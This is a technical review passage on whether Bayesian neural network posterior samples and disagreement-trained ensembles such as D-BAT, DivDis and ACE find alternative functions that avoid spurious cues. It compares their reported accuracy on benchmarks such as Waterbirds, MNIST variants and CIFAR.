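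Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images in selected directions. The HMC average performed much worse when the noise was along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, while the MAP network was hardly affected. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Small training sets also leave more directions unseen. With 50 training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP network 66.4%, but with 1,000 images both reached about 90%.

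### Why a worse average can come with better coverage

Disagreement coverage requires variation along unseen directions. If a border pixel is dark in every training image, a network that responds to it fits the data as well as one that ignores it, so an image with that pixel lit may be in the disagreement region. If all members of an ensemble ignore the pixel, they may agree on such an image even though other networks that fit the data would not. Posterior samples would reveal this ambiguity, although averaging them may give a worse prediction.

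A linear version of the cow and camel example shows how this could help with cues. Suppose each photograph has two numbers, a for the animal and b for the background, each +1 if it suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel. A classifier outputs "cow" when its score, wₐ·a + w_b·b, is positive. In the training data, a and b are always equal, so the data constrain only wₐ + w_b. For a cow in the desert, a is +1 and b is −1, so the score is wₐ − w_b.

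With the same bell-curve prior for both weights, their difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Half of the posterior samples therefore output "cow" and half output "camel", and five independent samples would include both answers about 94% of the time. A deep ensemble with weight decay would have no variety, because its members would all converge to the same two equal weights and give the photograph a score of zero.

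The posterior is much less balanced between the cues when one is weaker. Suppose a is only +0.1 or −0.1, while b is still +1 or −1. If the training data require a score of at least one prior standard deviation for "cow", a sample can label the cow in the desert correctly only if wₐ is more than five prior standard deviations above zero. Fewer than one sample in a million would meet this condition, so the animal classifier is in the posterior but would not appear in any realistic number of samples. Functions that use complex cues may likewise have little posterior probability in real networks, in which case sampling would reproduce much of gradient training's bias toward simple cues.

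A wide spread of weights does not guarantee a wide range of functions either. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, describe a network with one input, one output and many linear hidden units. Whatever its weights, it can only multiply the input by a constant. Even if the data determine that constant, the posterior variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as the number of units grows, because many combinations of weights give the same constant. Unlike variation in the weights on unseen pixels, this variation does not change the network's output on any input.

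The two papers by Izmailov's groups mainly report the accuracy, likelihood and calibration of averages, and neither measures disagreement coverage. The most direct evidence comes from plots by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues that follow 100 samples on eight CIFAR-10 test images. On some images, certain samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and others a probability near 0. This shows that the samples disagree on some inputs, but eight images are too few to show how much of the disagreement region the samples cover.

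HMC samples also fit the training data less closely than ordinary networks do. On MNIST digits with strong noise, a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network. Under a strict tolerance, some samples might not count as fitting the data, and their disagreement would then overstate coverage. Izmailov and colleagues concentrated the samples on better-fitting weights by lowering the posterior's temperature, which means raising the posterior to a large power. This made HMC about as robust as ordinary training, but a more concentrated posterior gives less probability to unusual functions.

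### Priors that reduce the noise

To make the average more robust, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues changed the prior on the first layer. Their EmpCov prior has the covariance matrix

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The weights can vary widely in directions in which the training inputs vary, but along a constant direction the prior variance is only ε. A weight on an always-black pixel therefore stays close to zero in every sample.

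In a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. In other experiments, the prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, especially on images from a different dataset.

The EmpCov prior helped little with fog and increased brightness on MNIST, which both raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel shifts a convolutional filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights, so Izmailov and colleagues tried a second prior that keeps this sum near zero. It greatly improved accuracy under fog and increased brightness but did not help with Gaussian noise.

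A prior that improves the average can reduce coverage. In the linear example with two equally strong cues, a − b is zero in every training photograph, so EmpCov would keep wₐ − w_b close to zero. All the samples would then give the cow in the desert a score near zero, and even a slight influence from a third cue could push them all to the same answer. EmpCov treats a difference between two cues, which the designer needs to know about, the same way as a border pixel, which the designer would like the network to ignore.

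*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior that gives each weight a substantial probability of being exactly zero. In its fully connected MNIST network, only 5% of the sampled weights on unseen pixels were nonzero. In the example with 50 lit pixels, this would reduce the standard deviation of the noise at each unit from 0.71 to about 0.16. But each unseen pixel would still affect about 13 of the 256 first-layer units, so the samples could disagree when that pixel lights up. The sparse network was more robust to noise than one sampled with an ordinary prior, but less robust than one trained by gradient descent. Arnstad and colleagues do not expect these single runs to have converged.

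Other work tries to increase uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. One of its examples has an input feature that is constant in training and varies afterwards, much like an unseen pixel. The method makes predictions less certain far from the training data, and it was more accurate and better calibrated under covariate shift than existing methods. This suits someone who wants a warning about ambiguous inputs better than suppressing the variation does.

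### Samples and spurious features

Izmailov and colleagues also tested a spurious feature by altering MNIST so that ten pixels perfectly indicated the label in training but not in testing. The table shows accuracy on the test digits.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| One MAP network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| HMC, ordinary prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
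| HMC, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

HMC with an ordinary prior was more accurate than a single network in both cases, but more accurate than the deep ensemble in only one. The EmpCov prior did not help because the ten pixels vary a lot across the training set, so the prior allows large weights on them.

Coverage is hard to infer from these results. Averaging did not improve the deep ensemble in the fully connected case, which suggests that its members made mostly the same mistakes. The large gain in the convolutional case suggests that those members differed. But without test images in which the ten pixels and the digit conflict, we cannot tell whether any ensemble member or HMC sample relied on the digit alone.

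### Faster samplers that start from trained networks

Sampling takes much less compute than it did in 2021. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once a chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that found that point. On CIFAR-10, they report 91% accuracy for a recent sampler and 90% for a deep ensemble, using a network with 11.2 million weights. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) applies the same sampler to an image network with 22 million weights. Prediction still takes a lot of compute because every sample has to process each new input. According to Sommer and Rügamer, it can take up to 1,000 times as much as with a single network.

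The advantage over ensembles varies. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* compares ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles whose members are themselves Bayesian networks. When the ensembles are large enough, the ordinary ones do as well or better on familiar data. The Bayesian ones can do better on unfamiliar data, but they then lose some performance on familiar data.

As with deep ensembles, a stable average requires fewer samples than good coverage does. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) presents a rule that stops sampling once the top class of the average prediction is statistically settled. On CIFAR-100, the rule used about 49 samples per image on average and gave the same answer as a much larger sample 99.8% of the time. But 49 independent samples have a 39% chance of including a particular function with a posterior probability of 1%.

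Coverage also depends on how far the chains travel from their starting points. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its chains from the members of a deep ensemble, and Sommer and Rügamer recommend such starts because the sampler then quickly reaches weights that fit well. They also say that in high dimensions a chain stays in a local region, that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of computation, and that exploring the posterior adequately is still a core problem.

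Arnstad and colleagues found that the choice of sampler matters a lot for a network with 5,852 weights that predicts house prices. They started four chains of each sampler from four differently trained networks. With two samplers, including a version of HMC, the chains reached the same noise level and test error regardless of where they started. With another sampler, the chains stayed close to their starting points.

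If all the starting networks classify by background and the chains stay near them, the samples may differ on unseen pixels but still all label a cow in the desert a camel.

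## How does training members to disagree find other functions?

Once an ensemble member fits the labelled data with a simple cue, nothing in ordinary training pushes it toward a different one. Disagreement training changes this by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = error on labelled data + α × agreement with other members on unlabelled data

where α sets the weight of the second term. In the cow and camel example, the unlabelled data might include cows in deserts and camels in meadows. If one member classifies by background, a second member that does the same gives identical answers on these photographs and incurs the full penalty. A member that classifies by the animal avoids the penalty and still labels every training photograph correctly.

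### Training a second network to contradict the first

Pagliardini and colleagues call their version D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. They train one network in the ordinary way, freeze it, and then train a second, separate network on the same labelled data with a penalty for agreeing with the first. For two labels, the penalty on an unlabelled photograph is

A = −ln( p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) × p₂(cow) )

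where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each label. The sum in brackets is the chance that the networks would give different labels if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the first network gives "camel" a probability of 99% for a cow in the desert. The penalty is about 3.9 if the second network does the same, 0.69 if it is undecided, and 0.02 if it gives "cow" 99%.

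With more than two labels, D-BAT treats one network's top choice as one label and groups all the others together. Each new member has to disagree with all the earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training two networks at once, but this was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complex functions. Training them in sequence keeps the simplest function in the ensemble, which is useful because that function may be the right one.

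D-BAT provably finds the second cue in a small example with two cues, the background and the animal. Half of the training photographs show cows on grass and half show camels on sand. The first network classifies by background with complete certainty. The unlabelled photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass in equal numbers.

For a cow on sand, p₁(camel) is 1 and p₁(cow) is 0, so the penalty reduces to −ln p₂(cow). For a camel on grass, it reduces to −ln p₂(camel). The average penalty is therefore

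½ × [ −ln p₂(cow, given a cow on sand) − ln p₂(camel, given a camel on grass) ]

The penalty is zero only if the second network labels both new combinations by the animal. The training data determine its labels for the other two combinations, so the network must be the animal classifier. The AND and OR rules also fit the training data, but each agrees with the background classifier on one of the new combinations, which makes its penalty infinite.

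The proof requires the unlabelled photographs to include both new combinations. If they included cows on sand but no camels on grass, the OR rule would have the same zero penalty as the animal classifier. If they included only the combinations from training, a network could not disagree on them and still fit the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues use the term "counterfactual correlations" for unlabelled data in which the cues occur in different combinations.

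The result also depends on there being only two cues. Suppose that the brightness of the sky is a third cue that matches the label in training, and that the unlabelled data contain all six cue patterns absent from training. A network that reverses the background classifier's answer on all six then gets the lowest penalty. The animal classifier gets a higher penalty because the animal and the background still match in two of the six patterns. Training may still find the animal classifier if it is simpler than the reversed rule.

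### Several heads with independent answers

Because two heads that always give opposite answers can still rely on the same cue, Lee and colleagues designed their method, DivDis, to make the heads' answers statistically independent, so that one head's answer on an unlabelled input gives no information about another's. They measure dependence by the mutual information

I = Σ p(a, b) × ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

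where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head outputs a and the second outputs b, p(a) and p(b) are each head's overall shares, and the sum covers all pairs of labels. In practice, they estimate these shares from the heads' probabilities on a batch of inputs.

Suppose each of two heads outputs "cow" for half of the unlabelled photographs. Their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69, if they always agree or always disagree, and zero if they agree on exactly half of the photographs. When all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the animal classifier and the background classifier agree on exactly half. They are then the only independent pair among the four rules that fit the training data.

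There is one unwanted way to make the mutual information zero. A head that outputs "cow" for every unlabelled photograph is independent of all the others, because its answer never varies. DivDis therefore has a third term, which penalizes a head if its overall share of each label differs from an expected share, such as the share in the training data. The full loss is

Σ error of each head + λ₁ × Σ mutual information of each pair + λ₂ × Σ label imbalance of each head

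All heads share one backbone, which trains along with them, so an extra head adds few weights. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, because the network also processes a batch of unlabelled inputs. On the toy problem with points in a square, two heads learned almost the same boundary at first. After about 100 steps their boundaries diverged, and each head came to rely on a different coordinate.

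Pagliardini and colleagues object that minimizing mutual information can favour the wrong function. In their version of the toy problem, the unlabelled points come only from the two ambiguous quadrants, where the horizontal and vertical boundaries always give opposite answers. The mutual information between the two boundaries is then as high as possible, so minimizing it selects a diagonal boundary instead. But Lee and colleagues draw their unlabelled points from all four quadrants, where the two boundaries are independent. The better penalty therefore depends on how often the cues conflict in the unlabelled data.

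### Choosing a head with a few labels

After training the heads, DivDis needs outside information to choose one of them. Lee and colleagues label the unlabelled inputs on which the heads' outputs differ most and keep the head with the highest accuracy. For digits joined to photographs of cars or trucks, one such label was enough to identify the head that used the photograph, while 32 labels were enough when the inputs were chosen at random.

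A single network's uncertainty is a poor guide to which inputs to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious feature can be highly confident on the inputs it gets wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on the background may label a cow in the desert as a camel with high confidence. A search for uncertain inputs would skip that photograph, even though a head that relies on the animal and a head that relies on the background would disagree on it.

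For randomly chosen labels, Lee and colleagues proved that the number needed to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ is at most

2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error between the best head and the second best. For two heads whose errors differ by 50 percentage points, about 35 labels are enough for 95% confidence. If the difference is 10 points, the bound rises to about 880.

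A person can sometimes choose between heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head. On a training image that both heads labelled correctly, one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so someone who knew the photograph was the intended cue could pick the second head.

### Penalties that need no unlabelled data

Unlabelled inputs with new combinations of cues may not be available. Teney and colleagues instead make members differ in how they respond to small changes in the training inputs. A member's input gradient lists how much its top score would change if each input value rose slightly. Their loss is

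Σ error of each member + λ × Σ (gradient of member i) · (gradient of member j)

where the second sum covers all pairs of members at every training input. The dot multiplies the two gradients value by value and adds up the results. If one member uses only the digit in an image and another uses only the photograph, their gradients are nonzero at different pixels and the product is zero. Two members that both use the digit in the same way have a large positive product.

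This penalty also affects predictions on new inputs. If a new input differs from a training input by a small amount d, a member's output is approximately

output at the training input + d · gradient

All members have to fit the training data, so the first part is nearly the same for each. The second part differs if their gradients differ, so their outputs move apart as d grows. The approximation becomes less reliable far from the training data, so the penalty controls predictions for cows in deserts less directly than training on unlabelled photographs of them would. Pagliardini and colleagues add that there are many ways for two networks to have perpendicular gradients and still use the same information.

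Morwani and colleagues remove the first network's main cue from the data before they train the second. To do this, they find the few directions in the input space that the first network relies on most and subtract each input's component along those directions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first network depends only on the linear cue and the second depends only on the other cues.

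Two heads trained independently on a frozen backbone had outputs with a within-class correlation of 99.8% on a dataset of digits joined to photographs. Removing the first head's main directions before training the second lowered the correlation to 78.7%. On three other image datasets, the correlation fell from more than 99% to between 91% and 94%, so the two heads' outputs were still very similar.

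### What disagreement training finds when every cue fits

The 20 linear classifiers that spanned the possible boundaries in the two-dimensional toy problem were DivDis heads. In the three-dimensional version, independently trained classifiers all used a similar mix of the inputs. Lee and colleagues found that the outputs of DivDis heads correlated much more strongly with individual inputs.

They also tested DivDis on the version of Waterbirds in which the background predicts every training label. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. Each method's ensemble had two members.

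| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Best member of an ordinary ensemble, chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

In a separate comparison, a single ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%. The baseline therefore varies between experiments, but it is always far below the result for DivDis. Without the label-balance term, DivDis reached 77.5%.

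DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on unlabelled images that included both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. Access to such images does not explain the whole gain. Lee and colleagues also gave labelled images from the same source to two other methods, one that added them to ordinary training and one that used them to retrain the last layer. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method did with 128.

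On sentence pairs in which negation words predicted the label, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy to 71.5%, from 22.8% with ordinary training. On photographs of faces, it did better than ordinary training in three of four tasks. In the fourth, where high cheekbones predicted wavy hair, it reached 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with ensembles of two networks on three datasets in which a simpler cue and a more complex one were completely correlated in the training images. In the test images, the simpler cue was random and the label followed the more complex one. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network and of the better of the two D-BAT networks, first when D-BAT used unlabelled images like the test images and then when it used a different kind.

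| Training images | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, different unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to cars or trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

For the coloured digits, the last column comes from an easier task with only the digits 0 to 4, on which an ordinary network reached 27.1%. The unlabelled images there were digits from 5 to 9 in random colours. Training networks to disagree about shapes they have no labels for can therefore teach a network to use shape.

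The cars and trucks were harder. When the unlabelled images paired digits with other subjects, such as frogs and cats, D-BAT reached 58.0%, not far above guessing. Such images allow a network to disagree without learning how cars differ from trucks. The 73.3% in the other column may be no higher because the second network still relied partly on the digit, or because this small architecture is poor at telling cars from trucks.

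Differences were usually smaller on natural images, where the spurious feature does not predict every label. On the original Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, D-BAT raised average accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%. Tissue images from several hospitals were an exception. D-BAT raised accuracy on a new hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from that hospital. When they came from a different one, accuracy was 88.8%.

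D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble often gave its top class a probability above 90%, while the D-BAT ensemble's top probability was usually below 70%. Accuracy on familiar images fell from 92% to 91.2%. This suggests that D-BAT ensembles capture more of the disagreement on unfamiliar images among functions that fit the training data, though the members could disagree without using different cues.

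### What the best member reveals about coverage

Choosing the best member helps only if the ensemble contains a good one. If either ordinary network on Waterbirds had classified by the bird, choosing it would have raised worst-group accuracy nearly to that of DivDis. Choosing the better network raised it by only 1.2 percentage points, so the ordinary ensemble's main problem was that it contained no good function, rather than that averaging had hidden one.

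Teney and colleagues' four-tile collages extend this test to four cues. Each column of the table covers one tile and gives the accuracy of the ensemble's best member on images where only that tile predicts the label. Guessing would score 50%. The DivDis result comes from Lee and colleagues.

| Ensemble | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
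| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis with 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| One network trained on that tile alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary networks used only the digit, so their function coverage was one cue out of four. Members trained with the gradient penalty typically each did well on one test set. With 96 members, the best one on each test set closed 87% of the gap between guessing and the last row for the house number, 79% for the clothing and 63% for the photograph. With eight members, the photograph figure was only 31%. Adding members helped partly because many still relied on the simpler tiles.

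DivDis came close to these results with four heads and about 3,500 weights, versus about 54,000 for 16 separate networks, but it also used unlabelled collages in which the tiles varied independently. With only two heads, its best accuracy on the photograph was 51.5%, which is unsurprising because two heads following one cue each cannot cover all four cues.

Teney and colleagues used test-set labels to choose the best member, which measures what the ensemble contains but overstates what a user without those labels would achieve. D-BAT's figures also depend on outside information, because Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation images in which the simple cue was random to choose between the two networks. Accuracy on data like the training data could not have identified the better network, since both cues predict the labels in such data.

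The highest of many test scores can also be partly due to luck. To check for this, Teney and colleagues trained 64 networks with the penalty on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then picked the one with the best accuracy on art paintings. It scored 86.8%, compared with 85.7% for the best of 64 ordinary networks. They then tested both networks on a different dataset, where the task was to detect horses and people. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a horse or person ranks above a randomly chosen image without one. The network trained with the penalty scored 79.7%, and the ordinary one scored 74.6%. The larger gap on new data suggests that the penalty produced a better function, not just a lucky first result.

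### Variants from 2026

Some recent methods train heads to disagree mainly so that their disagreement will reveal unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, to classify land use in satellite images. Five heads share each frozen backbone. The heads learn the correct labels on sharp training images, and blurred versions of these images serve as the unlabelled inputs, on which the loss rewards different predictions, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Anumasa and colleagues chose blur because, of the image changes they tried, it made independently trained networks most uncertain while leaving the coarse layout of the scene visible.

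They combined three backbones with five heads each and compared the result with a deep ensemble of five full networks. The score was again the AUROC, here the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. With a Transformer backbone, the disagreeing heads scored 97.1% on one set of unfamiliar images, compared with 95.1% for the same heads without the disagreement term and 94.8% for the deep ensemble. With a convolutional backbone, all three scored between 91.3% and 92.1%. The combined heads needed 38% fewer weights than the deep ensemble and were almost as accurate on familiar images.

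These tests did not measure which cues the heads used. A blurred photograph of a cow on grass still shows a cow on grass, so blurring does not create the new combinations that the D-BAT theorem requires. Two classifiers that rely on the background could learn to respond differently to blur and still both label a sharp photograph of a cow in the desert as a camel.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble's heads to differ without using unlabelled or blurred images. Each head converts the backbone's features into a short list of numbers, then uses the list to choose a label. Training penalises correlations among these numbers, both within and between heads. This worked better than making the heads' weights perpendicular, because a later layer can undo a difference in weights. On MNIST, a measure of how much the heads' lists differ, on a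 scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 both with no penalty and with perpendicular weights. The correlation penalty raised it to 0.520, and the AUROC for detecting digits absent from training rose from 88.8% to 94.4%.

On a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, the penalty raised the variance between ten heads' predictions to more than 100 times that of heads with perpendicular weights. This was about 40% of the variance in a deep ensemble. Yet the penalized heads were worse at detecting images from the other five classes. Their AUROC was 59.1%, compared with 64.4% for heads with perpendicular weights and 66.6% for the deep ensemble. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues attribute this to the small network's weak features, since the same penalty improved detection with some stronger features.

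## When does training for disagreement miss the intended function?

In experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Pagliardini and colleagues, a second network trained to disagree with the first often used a cue that ordinary training had ignored. Benoit and colleagues found that unsuitable unlabelled data or an unsuitable network can remove most of this benefit, and that adding ensemble members does not restore it.

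### The spurious ratio

The spurious ratio of a dataset is the share of its inputs that a spurious function labels correctly. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and the spurious function labels any photograph with a grass background "cow" and any with a sand background "camel". Training photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand have a spurious ratio of 1. A set of only cows on sand and camels on grass has a ratio of 0. If both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds, the ratio is 0.5.

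Benoit and colleagues proved that D-BAT and DivDis need different spurious ratios in the toy problem with points in a square. The training points fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and every classifier is a straight line through the centre. The true function is "x1 above 0", and the proof assumes that the first classifier has learned the spurious function "x2 below 0". These functions agree only in the training quadrants, so the spurious ratio is the share of unlabelled points that lie there. For a fair comparison, Benoit and colleagues trained the DivDis classifiers one after the other, as in D-BAT.

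At a ratio of 0, all the unlabelled points lie in the two ambiguous quadrants. D-BAT rewards the second classifier for disagreeing with the first on all of them. Several lines do this, but only "x1 above 0" also fits the training data, so D-BAT finds the true function. As Pagliardini and colleagues had objected, DivDis selects the 45-degree diagonal, because it agrees with the first classifier on exactly half of the points. The diagonal is wrong on that half.

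At a ratio of 0.5, the points are spread evenly over all four quadrants. "x1 above 0" now agrees with the first classifier on half of them, so DivDis finds the true function. D-BAT still rewards contradicting the first classifier everywhere, including in the training quadrants, and the only line that does this is that classifier's exact reverse, "x2 above 0", which gets every training label wrong.

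Between these two ratios, the second DivDis classifier changes gradually. If the ratio is r, the two classifiers agree on the share r of points that lie in the training quadrants. To agree on half of all the points, they must also agree on a share s of the ambiguous ones, where r + (1 − r)s = ½. This gives

s = (1 − 2r) / (2(1 − r))

In the ambiguous quadrants, the second classifier is wrong wherever it agrees with the spurious one, so its error rate there equals their agreement rate, s. The error rate is 50% at a ratio of 0, 33% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5.

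D-BAT's result at a ratio of 0.5 occurs only if the disagreement penalty outweighs the training error. If the second classifier had to fit the training data exactly, it would agree with the first in the training quadrants whatever its angle, and the penalty in the other two quadrants would still favour "x1 above 0". But D-BAT adds the penalty to the training error, so the designer has to find a weight α large enough to produce disagreement and small enough to preserve the fit.

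### The same pattern in images and text

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where the photograph was the intended cue. They set the spurious ratio by changing how often zeros appeared with cars in the unlabelled images. D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other ratios. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance because the digit and the photograph almost never conflicted. Tuning α separately for each ratio did not change the pattern.

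The ratio mattered less on photographs of faces, where gender predicted hair colour in training. Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.5 lowered D-BAT's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised sequential DivDis's from 84.8% to 86.1%. DivDis did as well as D-BAT even at a ratio of 0, where D-BAT did best. D-BAT can also do well at a ratio of 0.5, as it did on images of digits joined to clothing, where random pairing in the unlabelled images produced that ratio.

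Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on six image and text datasets in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They describe the unlabelled data by its mix rate, the share of inputs on which the cues conflict. With two cues and two labels, this is one minus the spurious ratio. DivDis again did best when the cues conflicted on half the inputs, and D-BAT did best when they conflicted on all inputs. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate, probably because some datasets had two similarly simple cues. The first network then tends to mix the cues, and disagreeing with a mixture does not isolate either one.

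Their own method, ACE, replaces the fixed ratio with a minimum mix rate that the user chooses. Suppose the minimum is 10% and a batch contains 1,000 photographs. ACE selects the 50 photographs most likely to get "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It then trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and leaves them free to agree on the other 900.

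If the cues conflict at least this often in each direction, two heads that each follow a different cue get the lowest possible loss. Other pairs can get the same loss, because they only need to disagree confidently on the 100 selected photographs. With a minimum of 10%, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% or more and poorly below that.

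The user therefore still needs a rough idea of how often the cues conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This gave a strong signal on artificial datasets and a weaker one on realistic ones, but they used the true mix rate and the test results to choose the cut-off. The work was partly funded by Aligned AI, a company two of the researchers are affiliated with, and a patent on ACE is pending.

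### The network and its pretraining

Even with suitable unlabelled data, the second network may learn a function other than the intended one. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on the version of Waterbirds in which the background predicts every training label. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for five of them, using the second network for D-BAT and the better of two heads for DivDis.

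| Network | Pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Unlabelled photographs (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision Transformer | Labelled photographs | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision Transformer | Filling in hidden parts of photographs | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

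Using the second-best combination instead of the best lowered D-BAT's score by about 10 percentage points and DivDis's by about 21. These figures are not directly comparable with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis, because Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the dataset and did not randomly alter the training images.

The best network depended on the task. Benoit and colleagues trained networks on product images and clip art from Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, then tested them on ordinary photographs. Both methods now did best with the Transformer pretrained on labelled photographs, where D-BAT reached 79.2% accuracy and DivDis reached 70.7%. But the same Transformer reached 75.9% with ordinary training, so DivDis lowered accuracy, and most of D-BAT's accuracy came from the network and its pretraining.

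Changing only the unlabelled data can also change which network is best. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the group as the correct label. They also used two other labellings of the images, one especially easy for a fully connected network to learn and one especially easy for ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agreed, so ordinary training should lead each network to the labelling it learns most easily. The table shows the accuracy of D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images.

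| Unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's easy labelling is always wrong, and ResNet-18's is right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's easy labelling is always wrong, and the fully connected network's is right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well when the function it learned first had a spurious ratio of 0 in the unlabelled images, and did little better than guessing when the ratio was 0.5. A designer therefore cannot judge whether a set of images suits D-BAT without knowing what the first network has learned. Benoit and colleagues constructed the data to produce this reversal, so the experiment does not show how often it happens in practice. When they repeated it with a Transformer in place of the fully connected network, the unsuitable images lowered accuracy only from 76.4% to 68.1%.

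### More members and two ways to score them

Adding more networks may not help if the second one misses the intended function. When Benoit and colleagues increased the number of members from two to five, using the second-best network for each method and dataset, the best member hardly improved. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT network stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth networks scored only about 45%. The best DivDis head went from 49.4% to 48.4%. On Office-Home, the best member went from 61.9% to 62.6% with D-BAT and from 55.9% to 53.1% with DivDis.

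DivDis got worse on Waterbirds as the number of heads increased to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training fails to minimise the penalty because it is an average over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two heads that still give the same answers add very little to the average. A penalty based on the worst pair might work better. Despite the decline, 64 well-trained heads might therefore still include a good one.

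Waterbirds also has only one planted spurious feature, so a third ensemble member may have little left to find. Adding members did help on the four-tile collages of Teney and colleagues, which had more cues.

Pagliardini and colleagues had reported that D-BAT ensembles of up to five networks did better than ordinary ensembles on the original Waterbirds and on Office-Home. They scored the ensemble's averaged prediction, whereas Benoit and colleagues scored the best member, so the two results are compatible. Averaging can cancel errors even if no new member is better than the existing ones. With two D-BAT networks, the average was more accurate than the better network on Office-Home (52.7% vs. 51.1%) but less accurate on Waterbirds (87.5% vs. 88.7%).

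*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy of both the averaged prediction and the best member for ensembles trained on ImageNet. The method needs no unlabelled data because it applies D-BAT's penalty to the training images, with more weight on those that are hard for the ensemble to classify. The ensembles were tested on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult for image networks. Going from 5 to 50 members raised the accuracy of the averaged prediction from 43.0% to 50.6%, but that of the best member only from 38.3% to 39.0%. The best function in the larger ensemble was therefore only slightly better, which the averaged accuracy alone would not reveal.

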